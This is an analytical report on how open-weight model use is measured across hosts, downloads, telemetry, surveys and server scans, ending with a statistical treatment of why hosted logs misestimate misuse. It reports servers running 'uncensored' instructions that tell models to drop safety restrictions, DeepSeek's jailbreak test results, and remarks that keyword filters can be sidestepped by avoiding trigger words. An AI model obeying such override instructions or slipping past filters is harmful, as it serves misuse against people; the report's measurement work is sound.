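In June, OpenRouter's open-weight share was about twice Vercel's, and in July Vercel's was about five times Databricks'. These gaps come partly from real differences between customers and partly from definitions. Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as open-weight labs, so its figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The OpenRouter compilation classifies each lab as either open-weight or closed, although Google and OpenAI publish both kinds of model.

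The shares also change too fast for an undated figure to mean much. Vercel's daily share rose from 28.4 percent on June 24 to 62 percent on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives 56 percent for August as a whole, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) gives more than 70 percent by October. Businesses may have changed their minds this quickly, but a few large customers could also have moved the figure by themselves.

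#### Large applications

If one application accounts for a tenth of a gateway's tokens and its maker switches the default model from a closed one to an open one, the gateway's open-weight share rises by ten points, even though none of the application's users chose the change. Vercel's customers often change models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four moved at least a tenth of their traffic to different models.

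Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out long tasks, increase this concentration. 观察者网 estimates that an everyday question uses about 1,000 tokens, while a programming agent working continuously for a day uses up to 7 million, as many as 7,000 such questions. Menlo Ventures found that agents generate 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production.

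Counting requests gives a different ranking from counting tokens. In October, OpenRouter listed OpenAI with 18.5 percent of text requests and Anthropic with 5.5 percent, yet their leading models processed similar numbers of tokens that week, 9 trillion and 8.23 trillion. The difference between token share and spending share is even larger. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models had 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August but 14 percent of estimated spending. Among Menlo Ventures' businesses, they had 19 percent of use and 4 percent of spending.

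#### Free offers and unnamed models

OpenRouter ranks the free and paid versions of a model separately, so the effect of free offers is visible. In one week of October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times its volume the week before. By the end of that week, it was no longer in the daily top ten. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also made the weekly top ten, and together the two accounted for about 15 percent of the tokens in that table. This traffic counts as hosted use, though anyone estimating lasting demand would want to discount it.

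A developer can also test a model on OpenRouter without revealing who made it. One such model, Space Bunny Alpha, ranked third over 30 days with 46.9 trillion tokens. Outsiders cannot classify this traffic as open or closed until the developer identifies itself. The company behind Z.ai did so for a model known as Ox Alpha, according to a TechNode headline from August, identifying it as its own GLM-5.3-Flash and releasing the weights.

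#### Tables of top models

OpenRouter's chart of leading models names nine and groups the rest as "Others". In the week ended November 22, six Chinese models among the nine processed 111.16 trillion tokens and three American ones processed 19.21 trillion. The Chinese models had 85 percent of the named volume but only 53 percent of OpenRouter's total, because about 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the nine. An analysis that counts only named models can be off by a similar amount. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) counts only named models when it gives open-weight models 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

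The cut-off also removes some developers from the data. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used OpenRouter's ten leading open models for each month. In its data, Meta's share of open-model tokens falls from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. People were still using Llama, but none of Meta's models was used enough to make the list. A developer with many moderately popular models would likewise show a zero share if none of them reached the top ten. OpenRouter also removes requests that users or applications keep private before it compiles the rankings.

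### Downloads

There are no token counts for self-hosted use, so researchers use substitutes, most commonly the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face supplied counts that include at most one download per user, per model, per day. The researchers then dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most of the analysis, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses.

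The paper states, "We do not claim that downloads directly measure deployment." A company that downloads a model once and copies it to 1,000 servers adds one download, while a test program that fetches the same model every day for a year adds 365. The serving program vLLM, for example, automatically downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test new code.

Hosts also download weights, so the download count mixes hosted and self-hosted use. It also reflects almost nothing about the volume of either. If Fireworks downloads a model and serves a trillion tokens with it, Hugging Face may record one download, the same as for a student who tries the model once on a laptop.

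Lambert and Brand list further gaps, since users can get models from other sites, such as ModelScope, and clouds keep their own copies. They still conclude that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This conclusion holds for their comparison between countries, where Chinese models lead on both measures, but it holds less well for individual developers. Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice the combined total of eight other leading developers. But on OpenRouter in January, the leading developers of open models were DeepSeek, with 31.1 percent of open-model tokens, and Xiaomi, with 27.2 percent.

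Size explains much of the difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked, and six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February as six competing companies combined. These small models fit on ordinary computers, but most of OpenRouter's most-used models would be hard to run at home. Downloads may therefore better reflect the use of small self-hosted models, while hosted tokens may better reflect the use of large ones.

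The clearest trace of personal computers in the data is the name lmstudio-community, a group that repackages models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them locally. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 to this group. Most of those downloads almost certainly went to people's own machines.

### Statistics from serving software

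The makers of serving software, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, can collect information from running copies. vLLM, for example, sends its developers anonymous reports on the hardware, type of model and software version by default, though operators can turn the reports off. A running copy is better evidence of use than a download, but the reports contain no prompts, and copies on networks without an outside connection can't send them. Organisations that self-host for secrecy are more likely than most to be missing from the data.

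Activant reports claims that vLLM and a competing program, SGLang, each run on about 400,000 GPUs in production, or roughly 2 percent of the world's supply. Commercial hosts also use these programs, so the figures do not measure self-hosting. Baseten, one of the specialist hosts Lambert follows, runs both.

Estimating tokens from a GPU count requires further assumptions. DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure reported that a server with eight GPUs could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write about 14,800. At those speeds, 400,000 GPUs running nonstop could read about 320 trillion tokens a day or write about 64 trillion. These totals would be comparable to the largest hosted totals, but real use is probably far lower. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found in a September 2026 survey that 81 percent of enterprises running AI in production said their GPUs sat idle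 at least half the time. Speeds also vary with the chip, the model and the length of the requests.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach people whose machines send no usage data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of developers in which 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But the 79 percent includes both developers who call an open model on a host such as Fireworks and those who run one at home, so it doesn't show how many use hosted endpoints. The survey also counts someone who tried a model once the same as someone whose product depends on it, and open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Mozilla campaigns for open software, which is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on the 79 percent figure.

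Survey respondents may not know how much of their open-weight use passes through hosted endpoints. In VentureBeat's survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 27 percent of those that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Respondents would probably answer even less reliably if asked what fraction of their tokens ran on their own machines.

Costs give indirect evidence about who self-hosts. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* estimates that running one's own GPUs becomes cheaper than using a closed model at two to five million tokens a day, but cheaper than using a hosted open-weight model only above 50 million. Vercel has an interest in this comparison because it sells access to hosted models, but its prices also suggest that self-hosting saves money only at high volumes. At its listed rates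 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 50 million tokens cost between $4, if all are input, and $9, if all are output, while a single GPU rented at $2 an hour costs $48 a day. An organisation that self-hosts this model at that volume must therefore have a reason other than price, such as a rule against sending data outside. Larger users can save money by self-hosting if they keep their machines busy, and a few of them could account for many tokens that never pass through hosted endpoints.

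### Counts of installations

In 2025, many Chinese hospitals announced that they had installed DeepSeek models on their own servers. Lists of such announcements identify some self-hosted use, but they count institutions rather than the amount of use, and an announcement can describe anything from a trial in one department to a system that every doctor uses. The lists also miss organisations that don't publicise their installations, and may include some whose "own" system runs in a supplier's cloud. Internet scans find some unannounced installations, but only on servers that can be reached from the internet.

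Even with a complete list, calculating total use would require an estimate of use per institution. If 1,000 hospitals each had 1,000 staff who asked 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens a question, they would process 20 billion tokens a day, less than a thousandth of OpenRouter's traffic. If each hospital instead ran 100 agents that each used 7 million tokens a day, the total would be 700 billion, 35 times as much from the same number of installations.

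## How does hosted use differ from self-hosted use?

People tend to use hosted services for very large models and to self-host small, compressed ones that fit on ordinary hardware. It is much harder to tell whether they also use hosted and self-hosted models for different purposes, because hosted services can classify the prompts they receive, but nobody classifies prompts across private machines.

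The most detailed evidence on hosted use comes from a study of OpenRouter's traffic, and the broadest evidence on self-hosted use comes from a scan of servers whose owners had left them open to the internet. Their results differ partly because the study counts tokens and the scan counts machines.

### What people do with open models on OpenRouter

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed metadata for more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They had no access to prompts or answers.

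Three of the study's five authors worked at OpenRouter. The other two, including the lead author, worked at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Both companies benefit if readers treat OpenRouter's traffic as a guide to the whole market. In *State of AI*, its own presentation of the study, a16z also predicts what the winning AI companies will build.

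The researchers used OpenRouter's existing subject labels to find out what people used the models for. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and answers, and ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google text classifier. The classifier gave each prompt one or more subject labels, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers discarded labels that scored below 0.5 and sorted the rest into broad categories such as roleplay, programming and translation. They describe the sample as opt-in, although OpenRouter now also includes customers who have not opted in. Consistent labels go back only to May 2025, so the findings about what people used the models for cover about seven months.

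Among open-weight models, roleplay accounted for about 52 percent of tokens and programming for 15 to 20 percent. Roleplay here includes character chat, interactive fiction and text-based games. Among closed models, by contrast, programming and technology together made up more than 80 percent of the tokens sent to Anthropic's, for example. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay because they are easier to customise and often have looser content filters.

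The mix also varied between open models. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40 to 60 percent of Qwen's. The overall figure of 52 percent therefore depends on which models were popular at the time.

The roleplay share also depends on definitions. In the paper, roleplay includes prompts that the classifier labelled as adult content, but in the web version Aubakirova and colleagues list adult content as a separate category. Adult content made up 15.4 percent of roleplay tokens across all models. If the proportion was the same for open models, moving it out would lower their roleplay share from 52 to about 44 percent. Most of the study's analyses also leave out prompts that fit no category. If such prompts accounted for, say, 30 percent of open-model tokens and the 52 percent figure excludes them, roleplay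 would make up only about 36 percent of the total.

The 1,000-character limit creates a different problem. In English, 1,000 characters are roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown to more than 6,000. The classifier therefore read about the first 4 percent of an average prompt, and about 1 percent of a 20,000-token programming prompt. Prompts often begin with an application's standing instructions. A companion app's request might open with a description of the character, so the classifier would probably label it roleplay even if the user was asking the character for help with a tax return.

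Token shares also give more weight to people who have long conversations, because chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message. After 100 exchanges of 200 tokens each, an application will have sent about a million tokens, although the conversation is only 20,000 tokens long. A fairly small number of people with very long roleplay sessions could account for much of the 52 percent.

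#### Small models and the claim to be representative

Small models, which Aubakirova and colleagues define as those with fewer than 15 billion weights, received a falling share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter over the year, even though developers kept releasing new ones. But the researchers warn against concluding that people had stopped using small models. People self-host these models more than any others, and that use is "invisible to any centralized API provider", so total use may even have grown.

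This warning is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that OpenRouter captures "a representative cross-section" of how people use language models. They cite the service's size and its international customers, but a large sample can still leave out whole groups. They acknowledge that the data exclude locally hosted models, companies' closed internal systems and some enterprise use. English also accounted for 83 percent of tokens and simplified Chinese for only 5 percent, although Chinese companies developed several of the most popular open models. The results are good evidence of how OpenRouter's customers use language models, but they don't reveal much about other users.

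#### Changes since 2025

OpenRouter's website still carried the December 2025 edition of the study in August 2026, but the most popular models have changed since the study's data ended. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage to more than half after March, nearly tripling its token volume. According to Tunguz, DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi models around the turn of the year, and releases from Tencent, Alibaba and others later changed the ranking again.

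These changes have probably reduced roleplay's share. In the 2025 data, roleplay made up only about 33 percent of tokens for Chinese open models, while programming and technology together accounted for 39 percent. Menlo Ventures found that agents generate most of OpenRouter's tokens, and agents also do a lot of programming. Roleplay could still have grown in absolute terms, since total traffic rose so much.

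### What exposed servers run

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports the results of a scan carried out with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. An owner can change one setting to make Ollama accept requests from anywhere on the internet, and anyone who finds the server can then see which models it has. The scan found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days in 2025.

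Many of the 175,108 servers were online only briefly. The 13 percent that appeared in more than 100 observations accounted for nearly 76 percent of the 7.23 million observations, while 36 percent appeared just once. The number online at any one time was therefore much lower than the total. UpGuard (2025), another security company, put it at around 20,000. CSO Online (2026) later reported more than 300,000 exposed Ollama servers, which could reflect growth, a different way of counting, or both.

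SentinelLABS found that Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether it counted servers, observations or days online. Of the quantizations, 72 percent were 4-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26 percent of servers, with models of 1 to 3 billion and 4 to 7 billion close behind. At four bits each, 14 billion weights take up about 7 gigabytes, so a model of that size fits on many consumer graphics cards.

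The scan could not find a laptop that runs Ollama with its default settings, or a hospital's server behind a firewall. It also did not cover other serving programs. People who leave a server open may be less careful than other self-hosters, or may be sharing it on purpose. SentinelLABS traced about a third of the servers to the largest cloud companies and another third to telecom and residential networks, so the sample includes many rented machines, not only hobbyists' home computers.

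#### Settings and conversations

The scan recorded how owners had set up their servers, but not their conversations. It found that 48 percent of servers advertised tool calling, the ability to have other software carry out actions such as running code. Ollama reports this ability for any model that supports it, whether or not the owner has connected any tools. The figure is therefore the share of servers that had a suitable model, and is weak evidence of how many people ran agents.

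At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, had standing instructions in a standard "uncensored" format that told the model to drop its safety restrictions. SentinelLABS treats this number as a minimum because it could read only the instructions that servers disclosed. The count also leaves out people who use models retrained to refuse less, which need no such instructions. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that these models were popular on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves.

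UpGuard was able to see actual prompts, which is rare. In March 2025 it found about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another program for running models, and 117 of them let anyone see their latest prompts. Of those 117, 50 showed a stock test question about the uncertainty principle in physics and 44 showed no prompt, so about four in five gave no sign of real use.

The three servers with by far the longest prompts were running chatbots for erotic roleplay. UpGuard watched two of them for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children. Three servers are far too few to estimate what share of self-hosted use is roleplay, but they show how a few active machines can produce most of the text in a sample where nearly all the others are idle.

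### Which differences are real?

| | OpenRouter study | Scan of exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Tokens processed | Servers and the models installed on them |
| Leading open models | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 |
| Size | Falling share for models under 15 billion weights | 8 to 14 billion weights most common |
| Age | New models often gain heavy use within weeks | Families from 2024 still rank high |
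| Purpose | Roleplay about 52%, programming 15–20% | No data |

Self-hosted models do tend to be smaller than hosted ones, because memory limits what people can run at home. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which would need about 336 gigabytes even at four bits each. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A company that runs a large model on its own GPUs is likely to keep the server behind a firewall, where the scan could not reach it. UpGuard's three roleplay servers each used a model with about 70 billion weights, much larger than was typical in the scan. A count of servers also treats every machine equally, although one busy server of that kind can process more tokens than thousands of idle machines with small models.

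Hosted and self-hosted use favor different model families, largely because the models differ in size. DeepSeek ranked first in the OpenRouter study with 14.37 trillion tokens, while Google's open models ranked tenth with 0.82 trillion. In the scan, Google's Gemma 2 ranked third and DeepSeek was outside the top three. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion weights, so people can run it on hardware that could not hold DeepSeek's main models.

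The way models are labeled may explain some of the remaining difference. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek made six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. A scan that groups models by their underlying design would count these models as Qwen or Llama, so DeepSeek could be more popular among self-hosters than the ranking suggests.

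The evidence for a difference in model age is weaker. Gemma 2 and Qwen2 both came out in mid-2024, and their makers had released successors by the time of the scan. But an installed model stays on the disk after its owner stops using it, and the average number of models per server rose from three to four during the year. Servers on home networks stored more models than others but were less likely to have one running. The label "Qwen2" may also cover Qwen2.5, a later series with the same basic design.

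Customers of hosted services keep using old models too. AI Ping is a Chinese service that monitors hosts and routes requests among them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that its customers were still using Qwen2.5-72B in late 2025, well after Alibaba had released Qwen3. The paper suggests that once a company has tested an application with one model, it has a reason not to switch. Some self-hosters run their own models for a similar reason. One member of r/LocalLLaMA complained that unannounced changes to a commercial service had broken their work, which can't happen with a model stored on one's own disk.

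#### Purpose

No comparable figures exist for what self-hosters do with their models. The best evidence of why they self-host is Lee and colleagues' close reading of 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted privacy, control over their software, freedom from restrictions and the chance to experiment without paying for every token. One used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' privacy. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 at the cheapest commercial service. Members also used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic roleplay.

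People may therefore favour self-hosting for confidential work and very large batches of text. Members also gave reasons to use commercial services instead, including easier setup, better performance in some languages and lower costs for very long inputs. But people who post on an enthusiasts' forum probably differ from hospital IT staff, and a study of the members' reasons does not measure how common each use is.

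Roleplay appears in both hosted and self-hosted use. It was the largest category of open-model use on OpenRouter, the main activity on UpGuard's most active servers and a regular subject on the forum. These sources give no good reason to think it happens mainly in one or the other.

### The same model at different hosts

Hosted services also differ from one another. Li and colleagues studied a sample of AI Ping's requests from October to December 2025, when the service listed 29 hosts. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which earns more if customers believe the choice of host matters. Among the 16 model families in their published comparison, the top five received 87.4 percent of requests. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which the researchers counted as one family, received 32 percent. Twenty-four of the 29 hosts offered at least one DeepSeek model, so customers often had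 many hosts to choose from for the same model.

Hosts mostly charged close to the developer's official price, but their service varied much more. When AI Ping distributed about a million DeepSeek-V3.2 requests among hosts, the answers arrived on average at about 90 percent more tokens per second than on the official endpoint. Choosing cheaper hosts for Qwen3-32B cut the bill for about 1.5 million requests by 37.8 percent. Neither comparison tested whether the answers were equally good. A host can use a quantized version, change the default settings, rewrite prompts or add a safety filter under the same model name.

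Some of these differences affect what people can use a host for, and so what its records contain:

- **Length of input.** Some hosts accept shorter inputs than others for the same model. A customer who needs to analyse a 300-page contract has to go elsewhere, so the first host's logs would suggest that nobody uses the model for such work.
- **Interface.** The researchers tested whether 18 hosts accepted requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. On average, 12.2 hosts supported the OpenAI format for a given model and only 3.6 supported the Anthropic one. Programming tools that rely on Anthropic's format can therefore send their traffic to only a few hosts.
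- **Errors.** Some hosts sent the code for a successful request along with an error message or an empty answer. Anyone counting successful requests from those codes would include the failures.

AI Ping's customers also used the same models for different purposes than OpenRouter's customers did. In AI Ping's labelled traffic, people used DeepSeek models mainly for knowledge and translation tasks and for technology development. On OpenRouter, they used them mainly for roleplay and casual chat. Some of this gap arises because AI Ping uses different categories and counts requests, while OpenRouter counts tokens. The customers were different too. About 89 percent of AI Ping's requests came from within China, although Li and colleagues caution that the recorded location may not be the user's own. A developer that saw data from only one of these services would get a distorted idea of how people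 use DeepSeek's models.

### Filters that do not come with the weights

Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and this behavior is part of the weights people download. A company that runs the model can add a separate filter, which isn't included in those weights. DeepSeek's own service has one, which Guo and colleagues describe in the safety section of their paper on R1.

After each exchange with the hosted version of R1, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, the system sends the exchange and a list of safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Someone who runs R1 at home gets the answer without either check.

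DeepSeek measured the difference with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe, safe or a refusal. DeepSeek then took questions from the same set and added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get a model to ignore its safety training.

| Test of R1 | Unsafe answers, no filter | Unsafe answers, with filter | Refusals, no filter | Refusals, with filter |
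|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |

The filter cut unsafe answers to plain questions by about two-thirds. It also blocked some safe answers, lowering their share from 69.2 to 64.2 percent. With jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers to most questions without the filter, and the filter stopped nearly all of those unsafe answers.

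The jailbreak result may overstate the filter's effect. DeepSeek combined ready-made jailbreaks with its original questions, so many prompts probably still contained words that would trigger the keyword check. A person who avoided those words might never trigger the review by V3. DeepSeek also ran these tests on its own system. Even so, the gap between 85.9 and 4.3 percent is large enough to show that tests of DeepSeek's service are a poor guide to how a downloaded copy behaves.

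When the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Guo and colleagues advise developers who offer services based on R1 to add a filter like DeepSeek's, but R1's licence does not require one. Another host may have a stricter filter, a looser one or none. Self-hosted use may be filtered too, since a school that runs R1 on its own server can add a filter.

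Filters affect the usage data as well as the answers. DeepSeek can count how often its keyword check finds a match and how often V3's review leads to a withdrawn answer. A host without a filter has no such counts, even if its customers ask the same questions. People may also change their behavior when a service withdraws an answer. One person might rephrase the question five times, adding five more suspicious requests to the log, while another gives up.

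## How far can hosted data mislead about the rate of misuse?

"Misuse" means requests made for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or breaking into computers. Hosted traffic is a very large but non-random sample of the use of open-weight models. People choose whether to use a host, and someone planning a fraud may choose differently from someone summarising contracts. The rate of misuse among hosted requests can therefore differ greatly from the rate among all requests, however many requests the hosts examine.

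### A worked example

Let *s* be the share of all requests that go to hosts, *h* the rate of misuse among hosted requests, and *u* the rate among self-hosted ones. Then:

overall rate = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Anyone who takes the hosted rate for the overall rate makes this error:

*h* − overall rate = (1 − *s*) × (*h* − *u*)

The error is zero if everyone uses hosts or if misuse is equally common on hosted and self-hosted models. It grows with the self-hosted share and with the difference between the two misuse rates.

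The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured *u*. Suppose people send one million requests, of which 60 percent go to hosts.

| | Hosted | Self-hosted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misuse requests | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Rate of misuse | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.26% |

The hosted rate is less than half the overall rate, and hosts handle fewer than a quarter of the misuse requests. The formula gives the same error as the table: 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.16 percentage points.

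Suppose the hosts tighten their filters, and the people behind 300 of the 600 hosted misuse requests switch to their own machines. The hosts now see 300 misuse requests out of 599,700, so their rate halves to 0.05%. The self-hosted rate rises to about 0.57%, and total misuse requests stay at 2,600. If those people had given up instead, the total would have fallen to 2,300, but the hosts' logs would look the same. A falling hosted rate therefore can't show by itself that safeguards reduce misuse.

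### The range of possible rates

A host that knows *s* and *h* but has no information about *u* can only say that *u* lies between 0 and 100 percent. In the example, that puts the overall rate between 0.06 and 40.06 percent. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40 percent of requests are self-hosted. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule that, without assumptions about the missing data, the range is as wide as the missing share. Collecting more hosted requests narrows the range only if they make up a larger share of the total.

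Nobody thinks every self-hosted request is misuse, but narrowing the range of possible misuse rates requires an assumption. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses the same problem with data from early in the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its people. Because tests went mainly to people with symptoms, the paper assumes that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. This assumption lowers the upper limit for the state's infection rate to about 52 percent.

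For misuse, the natural assumption is the opposite, that self-hosted requests are at least as likely to be misuse as hosted ones. This would raise the lower limit from 0.06% to 0.1% but leave the upper limit at 40.06%. Lowering the upper limit requires an assumption about how many times higher the self-hosted misuse rate, *u*, could be than the hosted rate, *h*, and hosted data can't show which multiple is right. If *u* is at most ten times *h*, the overall rate is at most 0.46%, and if *u* is at most a hundred times *h*, the overall rate is at most 4.06%.

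The share of all requests that hosts handle is also unknown in practice. With the same two misuse rates, the overall rate would be 0.3% if hosts handled half and 0.42% if they handled a fifth.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much a large sample is worth when nobody controlled who entered it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of such a sample's average as a product of three terms:

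sample average − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, which in the example is the hosted share. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much the quantity varies across the population. Meng calls *ρ*, the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait in question, the data defect correlation. If people chose hosts without regard to misuse, *ρ* would be close to zero.

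The identity is exact and needs no assumption about how the sample arose, as long as the recorded values are correct. It gives the same error as (1 − *s*) × (*h* − *u*), but in a form that allows a comparison with random samples. For the example:

- The middle term is √(0.4 / 0.6), or about 0.816.
- Misuse is a yes-or-no trait with an overall rate of 0.0026, so *σ* is √(0.0026 × 0.9974), or about 0.0509.
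- The error is −0.0016, so *ρ* is −0.0016 / (0.816 × 0.0509), or about −0.038.

The correlation can't be large when misuse is this rare. Even if all 2,600 misuse requests were self-hosted, it would be only about −0.063, so a correlation of −0.038 is not negligible.

Meng then calculates how large a random sample would have the same typical error. Its size is approximately *f* / (1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*², which in the example is 1.5 / 0.00148, or about 1,000. The 600,000 hosted requests therefore estimate the overall rate of misuse no more accurately than about 1,000 requests drawn at random from everyone's use. A random sample of that size would contain two or three misuse requests on average, and about 7 percent of such samples would contain none.

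A host that overlooked this and applied the textbook formula would report a rate of 0.1%, give or take 0.008 percentage points. The true rate of 0.26% is about 39 standard errors above that estimate. If all traffic grew tenfold in the same proportions, the reported margin of error would shrink by about two-thirds, but the gap between the reported and true rates would stay the same. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

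The same thing has happened in real surveys. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, studied a survey of Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. In April, its weekly sample was only as accurate for estimating this share as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Estimates from a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from randomly sampled addresses, stayed close to the official figures.

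In the example, *ρ* can be calculated only because *u* was made up. Meng points out that the data defect correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, since the sample contains nobody who stayed out. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used correlations from the 2016 American election to correct a survey from 2024, and cut the typical error in Donald Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. Hosts never learn the true rate of misuse of open-weight models, so they have no past correlation to use in correcting their data.

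### Reweighting the hosted data

Survey researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to groups it underrepresents. Hosts could try this with model size, because self-hosters tend to run smaller models. Suppose 80% of hosted requests go to large models and have a misuse rate of 0.05%, while 20% go to small models and have a rate of 0.3%. Together these give the hosted rate of 0.1%. If the proportions are reversed among self-hosters, and each model size has the same misuse rate as on hosts, the self-hosted rate is 0.25% and the overall rate is 0.16%.

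That estimate would be exactly right if model size were the only relevant difference between hosted and self-hosted use. But the true self-hosted rate in the example is 0.5%, so reweighting removes only 0.06 of the 0.16 percentage points of error. The rest comes from people who self-host because of what they plan to do. If fraudsters run small models at home so that no host can read their prompts, misuse will be more common among self-hosted requests to small models than among hosted requests to the same models. Giving the hosted requests more weight can't reveal that difference, and if everyone with a certain purpose avoids hosts, there are no requests of that kind to weight.

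*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) says that standard methods assume the recorded characteristics fully explain who ends up in the sample, but that there is abundant evidence of online samples in which the answer itself also affects who takes part. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) develops a correction for such cases, but it needs an assumed model of how people come to take part and background data from a separate random sample, which does not exist for self-hosted requests.

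Even careful weighting can leave a large error. Bradley and colleagues found that the United States Census Bureau's online survey overestimated the vaccination rate by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021, even though the Bureau had weighted it by race, education and other factors.

### Missed detections and false alarms

The example has so far assumed that hosts recognise every misuse request. In practice they count flags, and their software misses some misuse and flags some harmless requests. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest deals with this when it estimates how often users see posts that break its rules. If *r* is the share of misuse that the software catches and *a* is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags,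 then:

flagged rate = *r* × *h* + *a* × (1 − *h*)

For rare behavior, false alarms matter most. Suppose the hosts' software catches 80 percent of misuse and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. It finds 480 of the 600 misuse requests and also flags 599 harmless ones. The flagged rate is 0.18%, nearly twice the true hosted rate. It is closer than the true hosted rate to the overall rate of 0.26%, but only because the software's overcount partly offsets an unrelated error, the lower rate of misuse in hosted data.

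A host that knows both error rates can recover the true hosted rate with a standard correction, (flagged rate − *a*) / (*r* − *a*), which here gives 0.1%. The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, *a*. If the host believes *a* is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, it gets a misuse rate of 0.16%, and if it believes 0.15%, it gets 0.04%. A host that estimated *a* by checking 10,000 harmless requests would expect about ten false alarms, but could easily get six or fourteen by chance.

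The correction also fails when software misses most of what it is meant to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked the conversations of automated agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained real defects, and no formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. If the hosts in the example caught a fifth of misuse and had no false alarms, they would report 0.02%, one-thirteenth of the overall rate. Software that judges each request separately could easily miss as much.

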